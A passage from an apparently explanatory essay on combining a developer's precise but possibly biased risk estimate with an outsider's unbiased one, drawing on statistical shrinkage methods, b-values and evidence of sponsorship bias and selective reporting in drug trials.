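Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023), in *Adapting to Misspecification*, show how to choose the cut-off. They compare each rule's error with that of an imaginary statistician who knows how large the bias could be, and look for the rule whose error is never more than a small percentage above this benchmark. Their main example has two estimates of how much an additional newspaper raises voter turnout in American counties. The more precise but possibly biased estimate is 0.26 percentage points, and the noisier unbiased one is 0.43. The best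 cut-off here is 0.64, which keeps the error of soft-thresholding at most 46% above the benchmark, compared with 118% for the pretest. The pretest gives 0.26 because the gap is below its cut-off, while soft-thresholding gives about 0.36. The best cut-off for A and B would be somewhat above 0.64, because there is more to gain from using A. Still, lowering the cut-off from 1.96 to 0.64 in the example above changes the result from 1.48 to -0.19, so the step does not go ahead.

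Venter and Steel (1990), in *Estimation of Two Normal Means Which May Be Common*, also compared pretests with a gentler rule of this family. They conclude that the gentler rule is mostly better when the second source is at least about as precise as the first, as A is.

### Why no rule is always better than B

Every rule in the table is worse than B alone at some level of bias. This is unavoidable because B's estimate is admissible, meaning that any rule with a lower mean squared error at some biases has a higher one at others.

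Oberst and colleagues illustrate the problem with a source that contains no information. Suppose A runs no tests and always reports the same number. Moving towards that number helps if V happens to be close to it and does harm otherwise, but the group can't tell which without knowing V. In practice A does have information about V, but the group can use it safely only if it knows something about A's bias. It can estimate that bias only from the gap between the two estimates, which has a variance of 2.5. The bias is therefore harder to estimate than V itself, which B estimates with a variance of 2.

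There is an exception when the developers estimate three or more separate risks at once. Some pooling rules then have a lower total error than the unbiased estimates, whatever the biases are. But Oberst and colleagues point out that the error for any one risk can still be higher. A lower total would not reassure anyone who cares mainly about the most dangerous risk.

The choice between these rules therefore depends on beliefs about A's bias that can't be derived from the two estimates. A group that expects the bias to be small should use weights close to ordinary precision weights, and a group that has no idea how large it is should prefer the plug-in rule or soft-thresholding with a low cut-off.

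### The b-value

Lin and colleagues suggest a way to report results without first agreeing on how large the bias is. They calculate a series of confidence intervals, each valid as long as A's bias does not exceed a given size. The intervals widen as the permitted bias grows. The b-value is the smallest permitted bias at which the interval includes zero, meaning the combined evidence is no longer statistically significant. It is measured in units of the unbiased estimate's standard deviation, which is 1.41 for B.

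Suppose B's estimate is 1 and A's is 2. B's 95% interval runs from -1.77 to 3.77, so B's evidence alone is inconclusive. The ordinary pooled estimate is 1.8, and if A has no bias, the pooled interval runs from 0.56 to 3.04, which excludes zero. Allowing for a bias in A of up to 0.95 extends the interval just far enough to include zero. Dividing 0.95 by 1.41 gives a b-value of 0.67. Soft-thresholding gives almost the same figure here, because the gap is well below the cut-off.

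The developers could then argue only about whether A's bias is likely to be smaller than 0.95. If everyone agrees that it is, they can accept the combined evidence even if they disagree about the exact bias. The b-value is not evidence of how large the bias is. It is also based on a stricter test than whether V is more likely to be positive than negative, since A's bias would have to be 2.25 for the pooled estimate to drop to zero.

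Lin and colleagues apply the method to a well-known study of whether an extra year of schooling raises earnings. Comparing people with more and less schooling gives a precise estimate, but it may be biased because people who stay in school longer may differ in other ways. Using the quarter of the year people were born in as a source of chance variation in schooling gives a much noisier estimate, which they treat as unbiased. In the full sample, the noisy estimate is enough to show an effect. In the much smaller sample of Black men, it is inconclusive, and the combined estimate shows an effect only if the bias is small. A group of developers with a noisy estimate from an outsider and a precise one from an insider would often face the same problem as in the smaller sample, because their conclusion would depend on how biased the insider's estimate is.

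### Evidence from drug companies

Medical researchers have spent decades studying a conflict of interest similar to the one AI developers face when they estimate the risks of their own models. No comparable data exist on how far AI developers misjudge those risks. Drug companies know their products well, run large trials and profit from good results. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviews 75 papers that compare industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second.

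The usual checks on a study's methods did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most checks and were better at keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment (blinding). Anyone who weighted the studies by apparent quality would therefore have given sponsored ones at least as much weight as the others. The sponsored studies' conclusions also agreed less often with their own results, which is a good reason to ask a developer for its test results as well as its conclusions.

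Companies may sponsor trials of better drugs, which weakens the comparison. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different funders. For example, the antidepressant Effexor appeared more effective than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded by Wyeth, which made Effexor, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across 509 published trials, a drug appeared 0.17 standard deviations more effective when its manufacturer was involved. The average advantage over the placebo or the weakest drug in the trial was 0.35 standard deviations.

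These figures can be translated roughly into the model. A's estimates have a standard deviation of 1.22 across steps, so a bias of 0.17 standard deviations would be about 0.2. Cochrane's ratio of 1.27 would correspond to a bias of about 0.4 if an unbiased A were favourable half the time. Both biases are below the strictest limit above, 0.69. With a bias of 0.2, ordinary precision weighting would have an expected payoff of 0.334, only slightly less than the 0.337 without bias.

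A developer's bias could easily be larger, though. The trials in Oostrom's data were all randomised and double-blind, and measured patients on standard scales. A developer assessing its own model has no such standard outcome for catastrophic risk, and it chooses most of the tests and decides what counts as passing. More recent evidence also suggests that involving others may reduce bias. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in about 80% of those with mixed funding. Trials with different funding may also differ in other ways.

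The direction of the bias is also uncertain. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports the opposite pattern for laboratory research on these cholesterol-lowering drugs, although only three of the 49 studies it analysed had industry funding alone. Outsiders can also have interests, since a rival developer might gain if A held back, and an independent evaluator might attract more attention by finding a danger than by finding none. The assumption that B is unbiased therefore needs as much scrutiny as A's motives.

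### Selective reporting

Oostrom attributes most of the sponsorship effect to publication bias, with companies more likely to publish trials in which their own drug did well. The published results can therefore be biased even if each trial is sound.

A could do the same with its risk assessments. Suppose it runs eight, each unbiased with a noise variance of 0.5, and reports only the most favourable. The reported figure has a bias of about 1. Its noise variance is only 0.19, because the highest of eight results varies less than a single result. Selective reporting therefore makes A look more precise, and if the group set the weights from the scatter of such figures, it would give A more weight than before. The average of all eight results would have been unbiased, with a noise variance of 0.06.

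Registering studies in advance is a fairly simple remedy for this kind of bias. Leading medical journals began requiring it for trials in 2005, which made unfavourable ones harder to hide. Oostrom finds that the sponsorship effect was significantly smaller afterwards, and also smaller among registered trials than among unregistered ones, though other transparency standards changed in the same period. Developers could likewise announce their tests before running them and disclose every result, though this would not help if the tests were too easy.

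### The cost of ignoring insiders

Excluding insiders because they are biased can discard much of the available evidence. Industry funds an estimated 70% of clinical trials, according to Oostrom, so medicine would lose most of its trial evidence if it excluded industry-funded studies. Drug Discovery News reports that Oostrom favours making sponsors publish all their results over removing them from research.

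The same is true of A and B. Ignoring A when it is unbiased lowers the expected payoff from 0.337 to 0.230. Using the ordinary pool when A's bias is 1.58 lowers the expected payoff from 0.230 to 0.190, a much smaller loss. If the group thinks A's bias is either zero or 1.58, it should ignore A only if it is at least 73% sure of the bias. If the possible bias is 3, it needs to be only 36% sure. Both calculations count missed benefits as heavily as harms. They also assume that the group must either ignore A or trust it fully, when it could instead lower A's weight.

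A's estimate is precise because A has access to the model, but A's stake in the release biases it. If an independent evaluator with the same access could achieve A's noise variance of 0.5 without the bias, its judgment alone would have an expected payoff of 0.326. Pooling B's estimate with A's yields only 0.268 when A's bias is 1. In that case, the group would gain more from giving an outsider A's access than from finding the right weight for A.
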